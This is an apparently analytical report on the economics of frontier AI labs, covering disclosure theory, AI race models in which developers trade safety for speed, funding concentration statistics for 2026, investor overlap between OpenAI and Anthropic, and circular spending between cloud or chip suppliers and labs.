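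If this argument applied to frontier labs, investors could assume the worst about any lab that published nothing. But the argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the lab, investors believe what the lab discloses, and they know it has something to report.

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, as Zhu's slides on *Verrecchia (1983)* explain, a manager reveals news only if it is better than some threshold. Suppose that proving its value costs a lab $20 billion because rivals learn from the proof. The threshold is then $40 billion, and investors value silent labs at $20 billion on average. A lab worth $50 billion discloses because it is left with $30 billion, more than the $20 billion valuation it would get by staying silent. A lab worth $30 billion would be left with only $10 billion, so it stays silent.

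If disclosure costs $30 billion instead, the threshold rises to $60 billion. Richardson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that Verrecchia later found an opposing effect, in which the threshold falls because a firm with more precise information suffers more by withholding it. Zhu adds in the slides that the cost of disclosure may decline over time, so firms would release information late. For example, a lab might publish a training method once its rivals have worked it out.

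Silence is still bad news in Verrecchia's model, because disclosure costs every firm the same amount. Silence is harder to interpret if the best labs lose the most by disclosing, as in Yosha's model. Suppose disclosure costs $60 billion for any lab worth more than $60 billion, because its methods are worth copying, and nothing for the others. Labs worth more than $60 billion then stay silent, as do labs worth less than about $49 billion, and only those in between disclose. Investors can't tell the best silent labs from the worst, so they value each of them at about $49 billion.

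A lab may also be able to give investors some information without revealing its methods. Szydlowski (2016), in *Optimal Financing and Disclosure*, found that an entrepreneur raising money does best to reveal truthfully whether a project's cash flows are above a threshold. Suppose a project costs $60 billion and will bring in between $0 and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. Investors expect $50 billion, so they refuse to fund it. But if the entrepreneur commits in advance to reveal only whether the project will bring in at least $20 billion, a yes raises the expected amount to $60 billion, just enough to cover the cost. A lab could do something similar by having an outside tester confirm that its model reaches a certain score.

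Each of these models covers only a small part of the problem. In the survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) found no unifying theory of disclosure and warned that results from single-asset models can reverse when there are several assets. This is a serious limitation here because investors in AI choose among several labs whose prospects depend on one another.

### A race in which teams can cut corners

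In the financial models, a lab that reveals too much loses only its own money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how information about rivals affects safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

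The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. At a safety level of 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that affects everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

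Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. The model gives equilibrium safety levels under three conditions.

With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety slightly, the reduction raises its chance of winning by 1 ÷ μ per unit, and winning is worth e times the safety level more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe. The two effects balance when

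safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

with a maximum of 1, as in the other two cases. It may seem odd that a team wouldn't know its own capability, but the scholars thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses

safety = x ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1)

More capable teams are therefore more careful, because they are likely to win anyway. Weak teams take the most risk.

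With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead, d, over the second team:

safety = d ÷ e

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to lower its safety further. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could draw level at 0.6, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. The leader can't choose 0.8 because the second team would then lower its safety to win.

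If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Halving enmity to 0.25 instead has the same effect. A lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader take every precaution at the original level of enmity.

With enmity at 0.5, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
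|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, and concluded that more information about them can raise the risk. Whether public information is worse than private information depends on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters. When capability matters a lot, public information is worse because it leads to a dangerous winner whenever the top two teams are close. That is much more likely than every team being weak, which is the only case where private information leads to one.

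In this model, a $65 billion funding round could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which lab raises the money. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the round adds 0.1 to a lab's capability. The leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6 if it gets the money, and falls to 0.2 if the second team does.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds that extra teams usually make an AI race more dangerous, so it recommends encouraging teams to merge. If the cost of competing drives some labs out of the market, the race among the rest might be safer, though customers would have fewer suppliers.

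### Races that depend partly on luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. A state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

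where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time. If m is 20, it wins 98% of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level is again its lead divided by enmity.

The conclusion about information changes when luck helps determine who wins. When a race isn't very decisive, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so states that know each other's capabilities become much more careful, and public information is safer than private information. In the main numerical example, public information becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, exceeds about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. If no state knows any capabilities, even its own, the race is still at least as safe as with private information, but that isn't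 an option for a lab that tests its own models.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, because the way to succeed is clearer. A lab that trains a larger version of its last model seems to be in that situation. But if followers can copy a leader's results within months, a small lead may be worth much less than it is in Emery-Xu and colleagues' economic model.

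The scholars illustrate their model with four historical cases. In the 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The scholars suggest that proof of the real Soviet capability might have prevented the buildup. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and sped up the American space program.

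In the other two cases, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than try to catch up. The cases make the mechanism believable, but one example for each combination of gap and secrecy can't show how often it operates.

The missile case suggests that if a secretive lab hints at a breakthrough without proving it, rivals may decide they are behind and cut corners, even if the lab has achieved little. A very high valuation could have the same effect if rivals think investors have seen something impressive.

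A larger lead may not always be reassuring, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work. A desperate follower may then take risks that even a careful leader can't prevent.

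Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both sides run dangerous tests, each benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, their formula implies that safety falls by 45% when winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, unless safety was already at its maximum. This version may be closer to frontier AI, where several labs test and release powerful models.

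All these race models leave out funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues take each side's budget as given and don't let the sides choose what to reveal. In the financial models, firms do choose what to reveal, but there is no possibility of disaster. None of these models covers a lab that reveals its progress to raise money and thereby alarms its rivals.

### Keeping secrets from rivals and from regulators

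In the race models, information counts as public if the competitors know each other's capabilities, even if no regulator or citizen knows them. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers a wider audience and examines the effects of sharing different things separately.

Bostrom worries most about openness in research and code, because it would let more developers get close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working AI but needs six more months to make it controllable. In a close race, it might lose its lead if it paused. It would also struggle to use a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that open-weight models catch up with closed models in only a few months. If that holds for the most capable systems, even a secretive leader might not have the six months in Bostrom's example.

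Bostrom considers openness about safety methods clearly good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get more objective feedback on an AI's capability than on its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside researchers could correct that bias. He also generally favors openness about a lab's goals and how it governs itself, because rivals who expect to benefit from the lab's success have less reason to rush.

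Openness about capabilities is harder to judge. It helps the public and governments prepare, and helps governments see when to intervene, but it may also intensify the race. A lab that publishes test results for its best internal model informs both regulators and rivals. If it gives the results to a regulator in confidence, rivals needn't learn anything. Confidential reporting resembles a firm explaining its method to a single bank, except that a regulator doesn't sell AI or invest in other labs. Disclosure laws can therefore affect the race quite differently depending on whether they require confidential reports to a regulator or publication.

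Confidential reports would also let a regulator compare labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest agreements to identify competitors that are too far behind to win and give them money or technology so that they don't race. A regulator could try this without publishing any lab's results. But if it told labs about the gap only when the gap was large, labs that heard nothing would conclude that the race was close. In a decisive race, they would then have reason to cut corners. To avoid this, the regulator would sometimes have to stay silent about large gaps too.

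## What statistics show about funding, entry and technical lead

Sutton's theory suggests that the market for the best AI models has room for only a few firms. If so, most investment should already be going to a few labs, and it is. Published figures for their share vary widely because they are percentages of different totals.

### How much of the money goes to two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) puts this at 43% of all the money startups raised worldwide, citing the data company Crunchbase. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* puts the share at over 60%, citing PitchBook, another data company. Part of the difference is that Axios counts only US startups. The $217 billion is 53% of the US total for the half-year, which was $412.7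 billion according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026).

The Axios figure still looks too high. In PitchBook's report, companies with at least one female founder, a group that includes both OpenAI and Anthropic, raised 57.1% of US venture money, so the two labs can't have raised more than that. Axios may have used a different total. "Somewhat over half" is the safest description of the two labs' share of US funding.

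That figure still includes the $15 billion that Anthropic's investors had committed earlier and Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI. Without this $50 billion, the two labs' share falls to 46% of the US total and 36% of the worldwide total.

S&P Global (2026) measured concentration within AI instead. Rounds of at least $1 billion made up about 41% of the money that AI companies raised in 2024, 55% in 2025, and nearly 86% in the first quarter of 2026. The last figure covers only one quarter and includes OpenAI's $122 billion round. Without that round, the share would have been about two-thirds, still higher than in 2025, even though the 2025 figure includes OpenAI's $40 billion round. The $122 billion round therefore doesn't fully explain the increase.

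In the third quarter of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic closed a round of comparable size. AI startups raised $102 billion of the $159 billion in venture funding worldwide, or 64%, according to Crunchbase figures reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was lower than in the previous two quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier. A record 27 companies closed billion-dollar rounds, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second, but together they raised only around a third of all funding.

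| What was counted | Period | Share | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 43% | $510B, all startups worldwide | SiliconANGLE |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 53% | $412.7B, US startups | calculated from PitchBook-NVCA |
| All AI companies | First half of 2026 | 86% | $412.7B, US startups | PitchBook-NVCA |
| All AI companies | Third quarter of 2026 | 64% | $159B, all startups worldwide | International Business Times |
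| Rounds of $1B or more | First quarter of 2026 | nearly 86% | about $209B, AI companies | S&P Global |
| Rounds of $1B or more | Third quarter of 2026 | about a third | $159B, all startups worldwide | International Business Times |

Estimates of total worldwide funding vary. For the first three quarters of 2026, Crunchbase's figures add up to $669 billion. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a total of $698 billion. The accounting firm KPMG's figures add up to $731 billion, with $560.4 billion in the first half (KPMG, 2026) and $170.9 billion in the third quarter. A lab's share of worldwide funding can therefore differ by about a tenth, depending on which total is used.

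### An index for one quarter

A concentration index (HHI) combines such shares into one number by squaring each company's percentage and adding the results. It ranges from near 0 in a market with many small firms to 10,000 in a market with only one. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) puts US venture funding in the first quarter of 2026 at $267.2 billion. The five largest deals made up $195.6 billion of that. Subtracting the four deal sizes given in AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026) leaves $7 billion for the fifth, raised by the data company Databricks.

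| Company | Raised | Share of US total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122B | 45.7% | 2,085 |
| Anthropic | $30.6B | 11.5% | 131 |
| xAI | $20B | 7.5% | 56 |
| Waymo | $16B | 6.0% | 36 |
| Databricks | $7B | 2.6% | 7 |

The squares add up to 2,315. The thousands of smaller deals that made up the rest of the quarter's funding could add at most 70 points, because none was larger than the Databricks round. Four or five companies of equal size would produce a similar index.

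OpenAI's round accounts for 90% of this index. If OpenAI had closed it a few weeks later, in April, the index for the first quarter would have been about 780. In the third quarter, the largest rounds were $5 billion each, about 3% of the worldwide total, so the worldwide index can't have been higher than about 315, compared with about 1,500 in the first quarter. The leading labs still held their position but hadn't raised another huge round.

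The index also treats venture funding as if it were one market, but the companies that raise it sell different things. Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis and doesn't compete with ChatGPT. A high index for funding is therefore a sign of where investors expect large profits, and only indirect evidence about how many labs will compete to build the best models.

### Did other startups get less?

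Deals under $100 million made up 43.8% of US venture funding in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. This could suggest that the big labs are taking money that would otherwise go to other startups.

But the dollar amounts behind those percentages have changed little. Deals under $100 million brought in about $94 billion in 2024 and $106 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they brought in $51.4 billion, a pace of about $103 billion a year. The huge rounds seem to have mostly added to ordinary venture funding rather than replaced it. That makes sense because Amazon and NVIDIA, which helped pay for them, don't normally fund small startups in fields such as accounting software. Still, smaller companies might have raised more during such a boom if the labs hadn't also been raising money.

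The number of new companies doesn't suggest a general squeeze in the United States either. PitchBook estimates that 5,674 companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record. Worldwide, however, Lazarus found that funding for the youngest companies fell about 11% in February from a year earlier, and Dominguez reports that the number of deals fell 23% through the third quarter.

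Concentration is clearer among investors. Five venture capital firms raised 73.1% of the money that US venture funds collected in the first quarter, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Many of the same firms invest in round after round. S&P Global counted Andreessen Horowitz in 12 billion-dollar AI rounds between January 2025 and March 2026, and Sequoia in eight. If a few of these firms lost confidence in AI, several labs could struggle to raise money at the same time, whatever the quality of their models.

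### Models, customers and clouds

The output of AI labs looks far less concentrated than their funding. Akimitsu calculated a concentration index of around 490 for frontier model developers in 2025, using the research group Epoch AI's count of the models each released. About 20 developers releasing equal numbers of models would give the same result.

This method gives every model the same weight. Suppose 20 labs each release eight models in a year, and one of those models is far better than anything the other labs have. The index is 500, the same as if all the models were equally good. A lab that releases five sizes of one model also counts for more than a lab that puts the same effort into a single large one. Models used only inside a lab aren't counted. The low index shows that many organizations can build an advanced model, but it is weak evidence about how many can match the best one.

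Counting use instead of releases gives a higher index, 1,149, because people prefer some models to others. Akimitsu took the data from OpenRouter, a platform software developers use to send requests to many AI models, for a single day in July 2026. The largest provider handled 19% of activity and no other reached 16%. Open-weight models from Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of activity that month, compared with 33% for American developers.

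OpenRouter is an unusual sample, however, because its customers can easily switch models to save money. Its data also leave out people who use ChatGPT's website and businesses, such as banks, that buy directly from Anthropic. Activity also differs from revenue. If American models cost ten times as much per request as Chinese ones, the Chinese models' 66% of activity would bring in only about 17% of the money.

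Dominguez cites an index from the payments company Ramp that gives almost the opposite impression, in which 43.8% of businesses were paying Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% were paying OpenAI. Both sets of figures could be right if the market has split into many sellers of good models and a few sellers of the best, as Sutton's theory allows.

In cloud computing, three companies have 63% of the market, and Akimitsu puts the index at 1,410, which is higher than the figures for models but below the agencies' threshold. This figure uses revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary web hosting, as a stand-in for computing capacity. A lab that needs many AI chips in one place has fewer suppliers to choose from than the index implies, because one firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models.

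Frontier models are much more concentrated by country than by company. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the 2025 sample, and American ones released 68. The country concentration index reached 5,539 in 2026, although that figure is based on only 23 models. A US regulator that counted only companies would conclude that competition is healthy, but a government worried about depending on foreign technology would find that most models come from two countries.

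### Money and technical lead

Raising almost $60 billion more than Anthropic evidently wasn't enough to keep OpenAI ahead with business customers. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion over its lifetime and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Yet investors had valued Anthropic more highly in May, and by September slightly more businesses in Ramp's index were paying for its models. Customer numbers are an imperfect guide to technical lead, because customers also choose a supplier for reasons such as price and habit.

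xAI is a harder case for anyone who thinks money is decisive. It raised $20 billion in January 2026 and then merged with SpaceX in a $250 billion deal. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public and announced that it would buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion. In December, SpaceX agreed to offer OpenAI's models in the former Cursor product, according to a Reuters report that AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* relays. Coding tools often let users choose among several labs' models, so the deal doesn't prove that xAI's own are inferior. It does suggest that SpaceX thought its customers wanted something its own lab couldn't give them.

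The contrast between funding and output is sharpest among Chinese developers. AIAIAI.FYI, a website that tracks AI news and investment, estimates that private investors put $27.7 billion into AI companies in China between January 2025 and early December 2026, less than a quarter of OpenAI's largest round. Even so, Chinese organizations released more of the frontier models in the 2025 sample than American organizations did. In 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios described as powerful, cheaper than its American rivals, and a threat to the position of OpenAI and Anthropic.

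The $27.7 billion excludes government programs and spending by large companies such as Alibaba on their own data centers, so the real gap in resources is probably much smaller than the gap in venture funding. The site also calculates the figure indirectly, by applying countries' estimated shares of investment to Crunchbase's worldwide totals.

Axios also notes that investors had a similar scare in early 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong model. OpenAI and Anthropic then released much more powerful models and greatly increased their revenue. A cheap model that comes close to the leaders may therefore show the cost of following them rather than the cost of staying ahead.

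### Why the comparison is hard to make

The most serious problem with comparing funding and capability is that success attracts money. When Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, investors could see its fast-growing sales, which helped it raise $65 billion. A comparison of all labs would therefore probably find that the best-funded ones have the best models, even if the latest rounds had contributed nothing to those models.

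Timing could help separate cause from effect. If money improves models, then some time after a large round, a lab's models should improve faster than they did before, and faster than those of similar labs that didn't raise money. But it is hard to know how long this takes. Akimitsu reports that a new US power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Much of the money that labs raised in 2026 may therefore pay for models that appear years later. If labs compete for the same limited supply of chips and power, some of the money may only push up their prices.

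The statistics on funding rounds also leave out some of the richest competitors. Google and Meta pay for their AI research out of their other businesses, so their labs don't raise rounds. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had capital spending of $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's totals from their financial filings. AI companies worldwide raised about $488 billion from private investors in the same three quarters, so statistics on funding rounds may miss around half the money.

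Including the four companies' capital spending makes OpenAI look less dominant. Its $122 billion round was a quarter of private AI funding in the first three quarters of 2026, but only about an eighth of that funding and the capital spending combined. The combined total is inexact because the companies' filings don't separate AI data centers from others. It also counts some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic use investors' money to rent data centers that Amazon and Microsoft build.

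The comparison also omits labs that have failed. Inflection AI had a lot of money before Microsoft hired most of its staff, but it no longer appears in a list of leading labs. Looking only at survivors makes large rounds seem more effective than they are.

The figures fit the idea that a lab needs a great deal of capital to compete for the technical lead, but that funding differences among the richest labs don't determine which of them gets it. The figures don't rule out a stronger effect of funding that takes several years to appear.

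### The cost of getting in

The largest training runs are becoming more expensive because labs keep using more computing power. Akimitsu cites research that found training compute has doubled roughly every six months during the deep-learning era, or quadrupled every year. Korinek and Vipra estimate that spending rises about threefold a year, which is consistent with this if each unit of computing power becomes about a quarter cheaper annually. Google spent an estimated $130 million on compute for Gemini Ultra in 2023. If that amount tripled every year, it would reach around $3.5 billion in 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it roughly indicates what a new lab would need to spend to copy the leaders' approach.

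By contrast, the cost of offering a given level of quality has fallen. Korinek and Vipra also reported that OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92% within 20 months, which works out to at least 78% a year. Lower generation costs help a new lab serve customers with a model that would have been impressive a year or two earlier, but they do much less to help it pay for a training run that could put it ahead.

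Investors have nevertheless financed newcomers on a large scale. Half of the venture money invested worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 went to companies less than five years old, according to International Business Times. Five of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more were less than four years old. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $5 billion, as much as any company in the quarter. Very large rounds can therefore create new competitors as well as protect established labs from competition.

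Mirendil, among the newest of these labs, launched in June 2026 with a $200 million first round that valued it at about $1 billion, and raised another $1 billion in November. Rojas (2026) writes in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that the company didn't disclose its new valuation, but that earlier reports had mentioned $5 billion. If that was the post-money valuation, the November investors received 20% of the company. Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, helped lead a team at Google DeepMind, and its technology chief, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal research platform. At launch, Mirendil had only 20 researchers and engineers, all from leading labs.

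Mirendil raised $1.2 billion in its first five months, far more than most startups raise in that time. That is about 1% of what Anthropic had raised by June, and about a third of what one leading training run might cost if the $3.5 billion estimate is roughly right. Mirendil can't outspend the established labs, so it hopes to do the same research with far fewer people.

In October, the company announced that one researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code. Compute for the whole project cost less than $10 million, including early experiments, the final training run, data processing and running the agents. That would be a few hundred times cheaper than a leading training run. The project is most impressive for how little labor it took, since research teams are normally much larger.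 It doesn't show that $10 million is enough to build a competitive model, and a single project is little evidence that the method will work for bigger ones.

Mirendil also depends on the companies it may one day compete with. Google invested in its November round and supplies it with cloud computing. Mirendil's platform Lor, built to do the work of an AI lab, runs on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as open-source models and the company's own. Companies can enter this cheaply only as long as the leading labs sell access to models good enough to do research. Such access can be uncertain. In August 2026, months before its agreement with SpaceX, OpenAI said that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor.

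## What contracts and regulators' inquiries show about bargaining power

Labs much larger than Mirendil also depend on companies they compete with. Two of Anthropic's biggest investors are also its suppliers, and in 2026 Anthropic became the largest customer of a company that owns a rival lab. Bargaining power in such relationships depends on what each side would lose by walking away. Contracts determine some of those losses, but labs publish few of their contracts, so much of the evidence comes from leaks, court testimony, stock market filings and regulators' inquiries.

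### OpenAI's request to its investors

Investors usually set the conditions in a funding round. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 set one about its legal form, but OpenAI also asked them not to fund five other companies. Hu, Tong and Cai, in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, list three that build large models (Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence) and two that sell applications (Perplexity, an AI search company, and Glean, which sells search tools to businesses). The inclusion of the last two suggests that OpenAI also wanted to protect its sales to businesses and consumers.

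Such a request can keep a rival from raising money even if each investor's promise seems harmless. Suppose a lab needs five investors to put in $1 billion each, and only 12 are able and willing to do so. If nine of them promise OpenAI not to invest in the lab, only three remain and the lab can't fill its round. Even if one of the nine broke its promise, the lab would have only four investors. An investor who expects the others to promise therefore gives up nothing by promising too. If seven or fewer promise, the lab can still raise the money, but it may have to accept a lower valuation because it has fewer bidders.

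OpenAI could ask for this because investors wanted to buy more shares than it was selling, as the Financial Times reported at the time. A company in that position can raise its price, or it can keep the price the same and choose investors who offer something else, such as loyalty. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, not counting the $40 billion they were putting in. Unless the company had issued many other shares in between, a $100 million stake bought the previous October was now worth about $166 million on paper.

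The request, however, wasn't legally binding and didn't apply to investments that OpenAI's backers had already made. The Information reported that investors who ignored the request faced no punishment. One of the larger investors in the round told the outlet that OpenAI's objection alone wouldn't stop them from backing a rival.

Some investors later backed rivals. NVIDIA and the investment firm Altimeter took part in OpenAI's October 2024 round. NVIDIA committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic a year later, and Altimeter co-led Anthropic's $65 billion Series H round in May 2026. Sequoia, which had backed OpenAI since 2021, and Greenoaks, which had led a 2025 round for Safe Superintelligence, also co-led the Series H. By September 2026, at least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

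It is harder to tell whether the request harmed rival labs before it broke down. Anonymous sources described it to the reporters, but outsiders haven't seen its wording, and an investor who skipped a rival's round because of it would leave no public trace. All three rival labs on the list have since raised billions, so the request didn't cut them off from funding, but it might still have delayed a round or lowered a valuation.

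The growth of funding rounds probably weakened OpenAI's position. A few dozen investors can supply $6.6 billion, but a lab that needs $65 billion or $122 billion can't turn many investors away. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) describes both labs as increasingly dependent on the same pool of investors. In November 2026, when OpenAI had raised much less than it first sought, it was poorly placed to demand exclusivity. A very large round can reduce a lab's power over its investors, at least while the lab is raising the money.

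### When investors own several labs

Investors who own parts of two competitors may want them to compete less. Suppose a price cut would earn lab A $2 billion and cost lab B $3 billion. A fund that owns 1% of A and none of B would gain $20 million from the cut. A fund that owns 1% of each would lose $10 million, so it would prefer that A not cut its prices.

Economists disagree about how often common ownership of competing companies changes what those companies do. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same large funds owned shares in competing airlines. Other economists reexamined the airline data and found no such effect. Critics also question how a fund with a small stake would get managers to raise fares.

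Studies of startups are closer to the case of AI labs. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) found that venture capital firms with stakes in competing drug startups tended to hold back projects and withhold funding at the startup that was behind. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2024) examined changes in state laws that made it easier for investors to hold conflicting stakes. After the changes, startups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more money and failed less often. Both findings can be true, since a common investor might help most of its companies while cutting off the ones that fall behind.

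Investors probably have little influence over prices or research at the leading labs. All the investors in Anthropic's Series H together bought 6.7% of the company, and they didn't gain control of it. The same firms financed record spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't appear to be trying to slow the race. In the contest model, an investor with equal stakes in two equal labs would want both to spend less, because one of them will win the prize anyway. The firms' behavior makes sense if each fund considers itself too small to change total spending and buys stakes in both labs as a hedge.

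Investors with stakes in more than one lab could also pass information between them. A fund that knows when one lab's next model is due, or how much compute it has ordered, could reveal this to another lab or use it when pricing the other lab's shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a safeguard under oath in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Musk. He denied that OpenAI broadly prohibited investors from backing rivals, but said that those with ongoing access to confidential information would lose it "if they made non-passive investments in OpenAI's competitors", according to The American Bazaar. He also called the rule an industry standard, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

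Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous account of a private request, though Altman had a legal interest in making OpenAI's conditions sound ordinary. The rule also depends on what counts as "non-passive". An investor that buys shares without a board seat would normally be passive. Sequoia and Altimeter are harder to classify because they helped lead Anthropic's round, and it isn't public whether OpenAI then cut off their access. Even if it did, the cutoff would apply only from that point on.

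### Following a supplier's money

A strategic investor's money often comes back to it as sales. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines this practice and calls it "circular spending".

Suppose a chip company pays a lab $10 billion for new shares. The lab uses the money to rent compute from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on the chip company's products. The chips cost $1.5 billion to make. In billions of dollars, the cash moves like this:

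| Step | Chip company | Lab | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company buys shares | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Lab rents compute | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Cloud company buys chips | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Chip company makes the chips | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −5.5 | 0 | +4 |

The chip company ends up with $10 billion worth of shares in the lab for $5.5 billion in cash, and it reports $6 billion in revenue. The lab has exchanged those shares for compute. The cloud company has $4 billion left to cover buildings, power, its other costs and its profit.

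But the chip company gets this discount only if it would otherwise not have sold those chips. If chips are so scarce that another customer would have paid the same price for them, the shares cost the full $10 billion. The circular flow is therefore most valuable to a supplier when demand is weak, which is also when the lab's shares are most likely to lose value. If the lab in this example fails, the chip company keeps its $4.5 billion gross profit on the chips but loses its $10 billion stake.

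A cloud company that invests in a lab can get money back directly when the lab buys its cloud services. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. One cloud company told the FTC that a similar commitment had limited downside because, if the lab ran out of money, the company could resell the equipment or use it itself. At least one company said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but several companies' internal documents suggested that the two were linked.

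By 2026, Anthropic's cloud commitments had grown much larger than its suppliers' investments in it. In April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, while Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A few months earlier, Microsoft had promised to invest up to $5 billion in a deal that included a $30 billion commitment to its cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's investment could cover all of Anthropic's commitment in 2023, but at most 25% in April 2026. Microsoft's could cover at most 17%. The suppliers' investments therefore fund a shrinking share of their sales to Anthropic, and the rest of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

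| Supplier | Investment in OpenAI | Investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50B announced, $35B of it conditional | $13B, plus up to $20B on milestones |
| Microsoft | about $13.75B by October 2024 | up to $5B |
| Google | none announced | $10B in April 2026 on top of earlier stakes, plus up to $30B on milestones |
| NVIDIA | $30B in early 2026 | up to $10B |

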